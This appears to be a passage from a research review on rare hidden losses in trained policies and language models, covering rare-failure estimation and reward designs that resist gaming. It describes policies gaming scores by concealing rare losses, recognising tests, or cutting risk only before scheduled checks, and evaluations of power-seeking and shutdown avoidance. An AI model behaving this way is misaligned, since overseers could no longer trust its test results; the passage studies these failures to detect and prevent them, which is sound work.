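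Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once does not help much, even though a forecast that does well on one could do badly on another. Suppose the true distribution is G, and a collection of proper scores is strict enough that every forecast with a heavier tail does clearly worse than G on at least one score. If the truth is instead any one of those heavier-tailed distributions, the penalty for forecasting G has no upper limit across the collection. Such a collection can be used to check whether a tail is exactly right, but Allen and colleagues see no use for it in ranking imperfect forecasts.

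### Asking for VaR and CVaR together

The designer could also ask for a single statistic that describes the tail. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring function gives its true value a strictly better average score than any other report. Squared error elicits the mean, and other scoring functions elicit VaR.

No scoring function can ensure that the true worst possible return always gets the best average score. Suppose the worst return is −1 under distribution G and −10 under distribution H. If returns come from G alone, a report of −1 must score strictly better than −10. If they come from G mixed with even a tiny share of H, −10 must score better. But the difference between the two average scores changes smoothly with H's share, so −1 still scores better when that share is small enough. Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same impossibility for standard measures of how heavy a tail is. They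 also show that, in a wide range of settings, these measures can't be calculated from any finite set of well-behaved elicitable statistics.

CVaR is a less extreme case. It is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and colleagues describe a family of scoring functions that work for VaR and CVaR together. A simple member of that family, rewritten for returns at the 1% level, is

score = e^c · (c − v + 100 · max(v − y, 0) − 1)

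Here v is the reported VaR, c is the reported CVaR and y is the return in one episode. For any c, the average score is lowest when v equals the true VaR. The average score is then e^c · (c − CVaR − 1), which is lowest when c equals the true CVaR.

An honest forecaster reports a VaR of 1.2 and a CVaR of 0.08 for B, while one who hides the loss reports 1.2 for both.

| Report | Average score over all episodes | Score in an episode without a loss |
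|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1.08 | −2.30 |
| Loss hidden | 0.40 | −3.32 |

With this score, unlike the CRPS, the honest report does much better than the false one in the long run. But the false report scores better in every episode without a loss, so it has a 37% chance of scoring better over a test of 1,000 episodes. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even when a suitable score exists, its results can vary so much that ordinary samples are too small. The score also cannot detect differences that CVaR does not measure, such as whether a loss is moderate or much larger and rarer.

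### Checking the tail of a forecast directly

Allen and colleagues propose to test the extreme part of a forecast separately, using what they call tail calibration. They choose a high threshold t and check two things:

- Occurrence: the number of outcomes beyond t should be close to the number that the forecasts predicted.
- Severity: among the outcomes beyond t, the sizes should match the forecast. For each such outcome y, they calculate (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), which is the share of the forecast's probability beyond t that lies between t and y. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

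Strictly, a forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks in the limit as the threshold t rises towards the most extreme possible outcome. Both checks are necessary, because a forecast that gives large losses a tenth of their true probability but describes their sizes correctly fails the first check and still passes the second.

They tried this on one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Two statistical models corrected the raw weather forecasts, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution. The logistic model's average CRPS was only about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, so it badly understated heavy precipitation. The extreme value model did far better in the tail, though it failed the statistical test for severity at 5 mm and 10 mm. It passed at 15 mm, where its occurrence result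 was borderline.

A forecaster can still pass these checks if errors in opposite directions cancel out. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the forecaster randomly states either half or one and a half times the true probability of an extreme outcome. The forecasts are right on average, so the forecaster passes even though every forecast is wrong. Checking groups of forecasts separately can expose this if the grouping splits the overestimates from the underestimates.

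The precipitation study had 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations, and roughly 400 of them exceeded 15 mm. To observe 400 of B's losses, a designer would have to run about 400,000 episodes. In a sample with no loss, the severity check can't be applied, and the occurrence check provides little evidence. Over 1,000 episodes, an honest forecaster predicts one loss and a dishonest one predicts none, so if none occurs, the dishonest forecast matches the outcome better.

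## Can testing find the rare failures?

Testing can find a rare failure if the tester can make its causes more common, or can tell when an episode is heading towards it. Running the policy on randomly sampled episodes works only for failures common enough to be likely to occur in the number of episodes tested.

### Counting clean episodes

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, and the tester runs n independent episodes. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

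(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean episodes, and a bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If the test plan allows one failure, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,700 episodes.

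The larger the loss, the lower the bound must be. Policy B usually returns 1.2, while policy A averages 1.1. If the designer values B's loss at −1,000, B is worth choosing only if the loss occurs less than about once in 10,000 episodes, and showing that takes about 30,000 episodes without a loss. If the designer values it at −1,000,000, the test takes about 30 million such episodes.

Random testing is impractical for large deployments. An agent that will run N episodes in use can expect less than one failure only if its failure rate is below 1/N. Showing this takes 3N test episodes without a failure, three times as many as the agent will run in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure's probability is much lower than 1/n, a test of n random samples almost always measures a rate of zero, so it cannot distinguish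 a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Choosing the conditions

An investor who sees only a fund's returns has to wait for a bad year to discover hidden losses, but a tester with a simulator can set the weather, restart an episode from a saved moment and inspect the numbers inside the policy's neural network.

Suppose again that B's loss happens only on icy roads, which make up 1 episode in 1,000. If B always loses on ice, the first icy test exposes the loss. If another policy completes 3,000 icy episodes without a failure, its failure rate on ice is at most about 1 in 1,000, so failures on ice affect at most about 1 in a million episodes overall. Random testing would need about 3 million episodes to reach that bound. But the icy tests provide no evidence about failures on dry roads.

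Importance sampling turns tests under altered conditions into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester runs episodes under q, records F(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and weights each result:

failure rate = average under q of F(x) · p(x)/q(x)

If the tester makes ice 100 times more common, each icy episode gets a weight of 0.01. About 100 of 1,000 test episodes are icy, and if B loses in all of them, the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of that rate. Random testing would need about 111,000 episodes to be as precise. Greenberg and colleagues used the same kind of weights in training.

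The estimate is correct on average if every condition that causes a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. But a poor choice of q can make a single estimate misleading. Suppose the policy also fails in fog, and the altered test makes fog 50 times rarer. Most tests will then contain no foggy failures, so their estimates will be too low but appear precise. If a foggy failure does appear, its weight of 50 can make the estimate far too high.

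### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting treats a rare failure as a chain of more common events. The tester needs a score for how close an episode has come to failure. In a driving test, the score could rise as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. If L₁ to L_K are rising levels of the score, and reaching L_K means failure, then

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ after L₁) × … × P(reach L_K after L_(K−1))

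A common version works as follows:

1. Run N episodes and set the first level at the score that the top tenth of them reach.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N again.
3. Make the copies diverge, either by restarting them with new random events or by making small changes to their conditions. Keep only changes that leave the score above the level.
4. Set a higher level and repeat until enough copies reach failure, then multiply the shares that passed each level.

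If a tenth of the copies pass each level, the tester needs six levels to reach a failure with probability 1 in a million. With 1,000 copies per level, that takes about 6,000 runs. If the copies quickly become independent of one another, the standard error is about 23% of the true rate. Random testing would need more than 18 million episodes for the same precision.

Splitting helps only if the score passes through intermediate levels before a failure. If nothing in an episode changes before the loss, as with B, the score stays flat until the failure and splitting has no advantage. Fitting an extreme value curve to milder losses also fails in this case.

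### Searching with a failure predictor

The tester may not know which conditions are dangerous or how to write a useful score. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor to find dangerous conditions. A good agent's own episodes contain few failures to learn from, so they used failures of related but less robust agents, which also let them reuse data from the agent's training.

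The predictor estimates the chance of failure from an episode's conditions. The tester searches for failures by running the final agent on the conditions with the highest predictions. To estimate the failure rate, the tester uses the predictions to choose the sampling distribution q and then applies importance weights.

Uesato and colleagues looked for rare failures in a simulated humanoid and in simulated driving. Their methods found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than standard testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. Random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computation as training.

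The approach assumes that the final agent fails in conditions where weaker agents also failed. That is plausible for a humanoid that falls less often as it learns, but less so for a tail loss that appears only after the agent adopts a new strategy. If early versions of a factory agent never skipped inspections, their failures would not show which skipped inspections are dangerous.

A tester can also search for failures without a predictor. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes agents that on average navigated 3D mazes as well as humans. When researchers optimised the maze layouts to cause failures, the agents did not find the goal even in some simple mazes. If the environment contains other agents, a tester can train one of them to provoke failures.

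Finding a failure does not reveal how often it will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to happen in practice. It can also miss important failures if it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops before reaching the worst case.

### Rare outputs of small language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a random input would give one particular token the highest score. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as random English words and fragments of Python code.

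To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens for each combination of model and input type, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so random testing would almost always have reported zero. They compared four methods:

- Token-by-token importance sampling uses the model's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common.
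- Whole-input importance sampling takes a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score. It can therefore exploit combinations of tokens.
- Recombined activations are made by splitting the model's last internal activations into two parts and joining parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 inputs into more than 4 billion artificial samples.
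- The fitted-margin method measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score, and extrapolates from a normal curve.

The table shows the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, calculated from their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. It uses a single best guess for all tokens to represent random testing.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
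|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Fitted margin | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Whole-input importance sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The best method for each model was typically wrong by a factor of four to six, which is still useful for an event that random testing would miss completely. But these figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a new model would not have.

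The task was also much simpler than the failures that worry developers. It involved a single dangerous token, which a filter could block, whereas serious failures are more likely to involve long replies or a series of actions.

### Forecasting from a small test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used a small set of queries to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set.

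The forecast starts by measuring this probability, P, for each test query and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for the riskiest queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. If the riskiest query in 100 has a P of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a P of 10⁻⁴, the extended line gives a P of about 0.002 for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

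For the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They usually defined the harmful reply as one specific sentence, because calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes little compute. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

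Forecasts of the result for 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was always below 0.02.

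The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku more closely resembled ordinary misuse. It sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked whether each contained a keyword linked to useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

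Jones and colleagues also tested for behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that set it up for a particular job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no test instruction had made the harmful answer more likely than not, which is where a forecast matters most. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

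The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. A million queries that each have a 1 in a million chance of a harmful reply have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The experiments extrapolated to query sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, but widely used models receive billions of queries a day.

### Judging an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is infinite if a method estimates zero for an event that can happen. That is why they adjusted the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a measure that needs no adjustment. If p is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is

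∫ from p to e of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate has nearly five times the loss of the high one. The loss is proper, so an honest estimate does best. Because the loss compares the estimate with a known probability instead of a single outcome, it can grade methods only on problems where that probability is already known.

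Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method based on splitting. Webb and colleagues had applied splitting to vision networks in 2019, where a tester can change an image by small amounts. Text does not allow such gradual changes, so Parulekar and Liu changed the model's last internal activations instead. Their score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the best other token, and a failure occurs when the margin reaches zero.

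The tests used the same three models and range of probabilities, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombined activations did better than splitting because they tend to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

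The importance samplers often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had replaced those zeros, which probably explains part of their good results. Errors also varied greatly between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of 4 to more than 1,000), depending on the method.

The reference probabilities have errors too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Splitting may also count activations that no actual text can produce.

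### Following the promising replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt would be harmful. The method generates many replies at once and pauses at intervals to concentrate on those that seem more likely to end in harm.

Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01. At a pause, 98 look harmless and two look risky. The method copies and discards replies until each group has 50, but keeps each group's total weight the same. Each reply in the harmless group now has a weight of 0.0196, and each in the risky group has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the risky replies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the replies, but poor grouping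 makes it less precise.

In the main experiment, a small model, TinyStories-33M, continued a children's story, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The new method used 14,336 samples per run. The table shows the results of 40 runs. Efficiency is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number the new method used.

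| How the method grouped partial stories | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Latest token's activations from two layers, then toxicity | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Latest token's activations from one layer, then toxicity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Toxicity throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
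| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |

The first three averages are within 5% of the reference, but the data are not precise enough to confirm such close agreement. The reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The spread between runs is a better guide, and it shows that the best versions roughly halved the number of samples needed but that a single run was still unreliable.

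Those versions rarely missed the event altogether. The three that used activations gave an estimate of zero in 3% to 9% of runs, while plain sampling with the same budget would give zero in about 84%. Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that make harmful replies more common and then correct for the increase. Their estimates were further from the reference on average and varied more between runs.

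The experiments on larger models used prompts that try to extract harmful answers. Each run had 1,024 samples, and the reference probabilities came from 10,000. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average error was 14% for disinformation (reference probability 2.6%), 16% for hate and harassment (3.8%) and 26% for illegal goods (0.25%). None of these failures is extremely rare, so this experiment does not show how well the method works on large models when failures are.

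### When the test differs from use

All these estimates apply only to the conditions in the test. If no condition is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the tested rate. A tester who expects k to be 100 and wants a failure rate in use below 1 in a million must show a rate below 1 in 100 million in the test. If the simulator leaves out ice and ice occurs in use, no value of k is large enough, so this bound does not apply.

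This problem is harder for language models, because users can change their queries until one causes a failure. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make that assumption more realistic. Every method here also depends on the policy acting the same way in tests as it does in use.

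The tester also has to recognise a failure. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million episodes and the detector wrongly flags 1 harmless episode in 10,000. About 99% of the flagged episodes are then harmless, and the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high. A person can check the flagged episodes, but not the failures that the detector missed. If the tester uses the same cost signal as training, and that signal never records the loss, even a perfect search will miss it. Searching for conditions that set off the detector can also make false alarms more common.

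Liu and colleagues' reported errors don't account for the classifier's mistakes, since the same classifier judged both the estimates and the reference. But their method makes it easier to correct a definition of harm that was too narrow. In one test, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Re-scoring the old samples gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference when the groups were based on activations. The two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

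Toxicity scores did not rise early enough, because a story with a toxic ending may contain nothing toxic at the beginning. Grouping by toxicity throughout was therefore less efficient than plain sampling. The model's activations seem to contain earlier signs of where the story is going, but outside testers often lack access to them.

Some failures may have no detectable warning signs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that produces a particular output is hopeless. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal workings can estimate a failure's probability without finding an example of it. An early method that recombined the model's activations was less accurate than importance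 sampling, even with many more samples.

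## Which reward designs are harder to game?

The designs hardest to game penalise a policy for a loss it could cause, even if that loss has not happened. A penalty that rises steeply with the size of a loss also helps, but only if the loss occurs in training and the cost signal records all of it.

### A performance measure that resists manipulation

Finance has a performance measure built to resist gaming. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, start from the observation that anyone judged by a known measure has an incentive to game it. The journal version (2007) adds that gaming has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. According to Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, they required four things of a better measure:

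- It gives each fund a single number, so that it can rank them.
- It depends on percentage returns and not on the amount of money in the fund.
- A manager without special information cannot expect a higher score by departing from the benchmark portfolio, but an informed manager can.
- It is consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices.

Under these conditions, the score is an average, over the fund's history, of some function of each period's return. The function must be increasing, so that free extra money raises the score. It must also be concave, meaning that each further gain adds less than the one before. Otherwise, a manager could raise the score just by borrowing to enlarge every bet. Each period must count separately, so that past results don't affect which bet is best next. Under a Sharpe ratio, they do, and a manager can gain by raising the stakes after a bad start.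 The function must also be a power of the return, which fits the market theory and ranks bets the same way for small and large funds.

The resulting measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ) · Δt) · ln( (1/T) · Σ [(1 + r_t)/(1 + f_t)]^(1 − ρ) )

Here T is the number of periods, Δt the length of each in years, r_t the fund's return in period t and f_t the safe rate. The constant ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. The sum divided by T is the average power utility, and the logarithm turns it into an annual rate. A fund with a Θ of 0.03 is as good as a riskless asset that pays 3% a year above the safe rate.

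With ρ at 3, the exponent is −2, so a period that halves the fund's money adds 4 to the sum and one that doubles it adds 0.25. A lower sum gives a higher Θ. A period that wipes out the fund makes the sum infinite and Θ minus infinity. The two-strike option portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than its index, but its expected Θ is minus infinity because it can lose everything.

### What "manipulation-proof" does not promise

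The protection depends on choosing ρ so that the benchmark is the best portfolio for an uninformed investor. If the benchmark's return r_b is lognormal, the right value is

ρ = (ln E[1 + r_b] − ln(1 + f)) / Var[ln(1 + r_b)]

For the invented market with a crash, an ordinary year and a boom, this formula gives a ρ of about 5.2. At that value and a safe rate of zero, the index scores 0.47% and the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio scores 0.45%, which reverses their Sharpe ranking. With ρ at 3, the highest-Sharpe portfolio is ahead again, by 0.71% to 0.70%. Even at 5.2, an uninformed manager could score 0.49% with a different portfolio, because prices in this market don't fit a power function exactly.

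The guarantee also applies to expected scores, not to every record. If Foster and Young's mimic copies a record of 10% a year above the benchmark and survives, its score is 9.5% at any ρ, the same as a skilled manager's.

Even when losses appear in the record, the extra penalty for a long loss tail can be small. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated it for a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and ρ at 3. A skewness of −1, which means large losses are more common than equally large gains, raised the total risk penalty by only about 3%. The extra penalty was much larger at high volatility or high ρ.

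In *Gauging Form PF*, Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay (2015) also point out that managers can still game a pay scheme based on a manipulation-proof measure, and that any measure of past performance can miss a later change of strategy.

A related statistic, the doubt ratio, flags records that look too smooth. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus 1. Rácz reports that Brown and colleagues found 34 suspiciously high ratios, all above 150, among 1,710 hedge funds, and that other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of the 34. But the ratio cannot distinguish a policy that truly returns 1.2 every time from policy B before its first loss, because it is infinite for both.

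### Penalties that grow without limit

Power utility suits wealth, which grows by percentages and cannot usefully fall below zero. An agent's return is a sum of rewards and can be negative, so exponential utility is a more natural choice. For a return G and risk aversion a, it values a policy at

−(1/a) · ln E[e^(−aG)]

This is the sure return the agent would accept in place of the gamble. Its negative is called the entropic risk measure. The table shows it for policies A and B with a = 1.

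| What the calculation uses | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution of returns | 0.980 | −3.106 |
| Sample without B's loss | 0.980 | 1.2 |
| Returns floored at −1 | 0.980 | 1.192 |

With the true distribution, exponential utility ranks B well below A. It also blocks the ways of gaming CVaR, because it is sensitive to large losses and CVaR is not. If B's loss is changed to 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or to 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 100,000, its CVaR rises slightly, but its exponential value falls to about −91 or −988 respectively. Taking B's gamble eight times at once raises the CVaR above A's but lowers the exponential value to about −73.

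Giving bad outcomes extra weight by rank is not enough. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023), Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues sort each batch of episodes by return and give the worse ones more weight in the update. They report that pessimistic weights reduced cost and raised reward in Safety Gym's simulated robot tasks. One of their pessimistic settings would give a loss that occurs once in 1,000 episodes about 4.8 times its normal weight. Under that setting, B still scores higher than A, at 1.15 to 0.91.

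Another advantage of exponential utility over CVaR is that an agent can optimise it one step at a time. The return so far only multiplies the average in the formula by a constant, so it doesn't affect which action is best next, and early losses give the agent no reason to gamble.

The drawback is that a steep penalty can rule out risks worth taking. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 1.2 and a gamble that gives 2.2 but has a 1 in a million chance of giving −15. The gamble nearly doubles the average return. When a = 1, the gamble's penalised value is −1.22, so the agent refuses it. When a = 0.5, the value is 2.19, so the agent accepts. A designer may have no good way to choose between these settings, because the right one depends on how harmful a loss of 15 is.

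### Estimating a steep penalty

The last two rows of the table show that exponential utility does not help when losses are missing from the sample or the record. It can also produce values so large that designers clip them to stabilise training, which hides the loss again. In the first row, for example, the loss contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to an average whose other terms are about 0.3.

The estimates are also too optimistic on average. In 1,000 episodes of B, the estimated value is 1.2 if no loss occurs, −3.1 if one does and −3.8 if two do. The average estimate is about −1.7, well above the true value of −3.1. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that this bias is always optimistic, because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. In the paper's insurance example, cautious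 insurers significantly underestimated the risk even with 500 samples, although the losses included no separate catastrophe.

One way to correct the bias is to fit a distribution to the data, with one component for the tail, and simulate how far the usual estimate falls short. Like extreme value methods, this helps only if the data contain some information about the shape of the tail.

Better algorithms can't remove the problem either. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, prove that in the worst case the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to

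e^(a · G_max)

where G_max is the largest return possible in one episode. With a at 1, raising G_max from 10 to 20 multiplies this factor by about 22,000. For a risk-averse agent, the hard cases are tasks with a failure so rare that the agent seldom meets it, but bad enough to decide which policy is best. Their own algorithm nearly matches the bound.

The same exponential growth appears in discounted tasks, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the episode's length. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for agents that can query a simulator at will, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) shows it for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

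### Charging for exposure

A designer can avoid waiting for a rare loss by testing what the policy would lose in chosen scenarios and charging for that:

score(π) = E[G] − λ · (largest loss of π in any listed scenario)

Suppose B's loss happens only on ice, and an icy road is on the list. The penalty then includes B's loss of 10 at every update, however rare ice is. A scores higher than B for any λ above about 0.009, even if the training sample contains no ice.

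Penalising the agent for its losses in a list of simulated scenarios prevents two kinds of gaming in those scenarios, because the penalty doesn't depend on how often a loss occurs and reflects its full size. This method can also deal with a poor cost signal if the designer measures the harm separately in each scenario, which is practical when there are only a few. However, the designer has to write the list and run extra simulations, and the penalty makes the agent too cautious if a scenario is nearly impossible.

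A policy can game a penalty based on a list of scenarios by moving its losses into scenarios that aren't on the list. Suppose a trading agent is penalised for what it would lose if the index fell by 20%. For each dollar invested, it can sell ten put options, each on $1 of the index with a strike of $0.75. It would lose nothing on the options in the 20% scenario, but if the index falls by 40%, it loses $1.50 on them for each dollar invested. Testing a range of falls prevents this particular trick.

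Flood and colleagues measured how much risk a fund can hide while reporting the same exposures. They simulated portfolios that would look the same on Form PF, which large US hedge funds use to report their exposures to regulators, and searched for the riskiest ones. For one share-trading strategy, the highest expected shortfall was 85% to 278% above the median, depending on how they calculated it. When the portfolios also had to report similar VaRs, it was 15% to 85% above the median. So VaR, which is easy to game on its own, can still be useful alongside other measures.

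An agent penalised for exposure only at fixed steps could learn to cut its risk just before each one, so the designer should measure exposure at random times. Flood and colleagues cite evidence of similar behaviour in one US lending market, where borrowers hide billions of dollars of debt at the end of each quarter, when they have to report. The evidence from Form PF concerns reporting by funds and does not show how a trained agent would respond to an exposure penalty.

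### Training on scenarios that an adversary finds

If the designer doesn't know which scenarios to list, a search program can look for conditions in which the current policy does badly. The designer adds those conditions to training, updates the policy and searches again. If the search finds ice and the designer puts it in a tenth of all episodes, B's average return falls from 1.19 to 0.08, far below A's.

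The search can find losses missing from the sample if the simulator can produce them, but it doesn't determine how much they should count. If the designer weights the icy episodes back to their true frequency, B's average returns to 1.19 and an agent that maximises the average prefers B again. Without this reweighting, the agent behaves as if ice were 100 times more common than it is, which amounts to a penalty of arbitrary size. The search also cannot find harm that the cost signal doesn't record.

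The main drawbacks are computing time and excessive caution, which can result if the search program settles on conditions that never occur in use. A policy can also pass by recognising the test. If every icy road in the simulator has the same texture, the policy may learn to slow down only on that texture.

Greenberg and colleagues' sampler is the best evidence that this can work, but it dealt with dangers far more common than B's loss. Uesato and colleagues' failure search dealt with rarer events, but it was a testing method.

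### Inspecting the strategy

The Japan Times' *U.S. hedge funds the sting is in the tail* (2008) compares choosing a hedge fund to shopping for a fast car without being allowed to look under the hood. Flood and colleagues conclude that only detailed information about holdings can stop a manager determined to deceive. Foster and Young also call for transparency.

Inspection can close all three escape routes, because an inspector may recognise a danger that has never occurred and so has never affected a score. An inspector who sees that a fund has sold thousands of options that pay out in a crash can estimate roughly how much the fund would lose in one. The same check works for a trading agent, whose positions are on record. A robot's neural network has no comparable record of its risks, so the inspector has to test how it responds to chosen situations or study its internal activations.

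That takes expert time and is too slow to repeat at every update. Designers may also have to give up some performance by using a simpler policy that people can understand.

Inspection is easier to game when it is used to select policies. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of risky policies and the designer keeps submitting new ones. The chance that at least one of 20 risky policies passes is 88%. If one does, the designer has selected a policy whose risk the inspector cannot recognise.

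Few experiments have tested hidden tail losses directly. Liu and colleagues found early signs of toxic endings in a small language model's activations, which suggests that inspecting activations can reveal some dangers in advance. They did not use those signs to approve or reject a policy.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy can limit how far training moves away from it. *Correlated Proxies* measures the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure, written μ, is the share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The training objective is

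average proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. The distance is

χ² = Σ μ_new²/μ_trusted − 1

The χ² distance puts far more weight on rare behaviour than the KL divergence does. If the new policy makes some action 1,000 times as common, the ratio enters the χ² distance as 1,000 and the KL divergence as its natural logarithm, about 6.9.

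The objective comes from a lower bound on the true reward, so if the bound is positive, the new policy is better than the trusted one on average. The bound rests on a standard inequality, which also applies to losses:

increase in average loss ≤ (standard deviation of the trusted policy's loss) · √χ²

If the trusted policy loses 1,000 in one of every 100,000 steps, the standard deviation of its loss per step is about 3.2. With a χ² divergence of 0.1, the average loss can rise by at most 1 per step. KL cannot provide such a limit for heavy tails, but the χ² limit still allows the loss to become 100 times as frequent.

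The researchers tested the method on five tasks with flawed proxy rewards and compared it with the usual KL penalty on action probabilities, which ignores the states those actions lead to. The table shows the true reward (higher is better). For language models, the action-based and state-based distances are equivalent, so the difference there comes only from using χ² instead of KL.

| Task | Trusted policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
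|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
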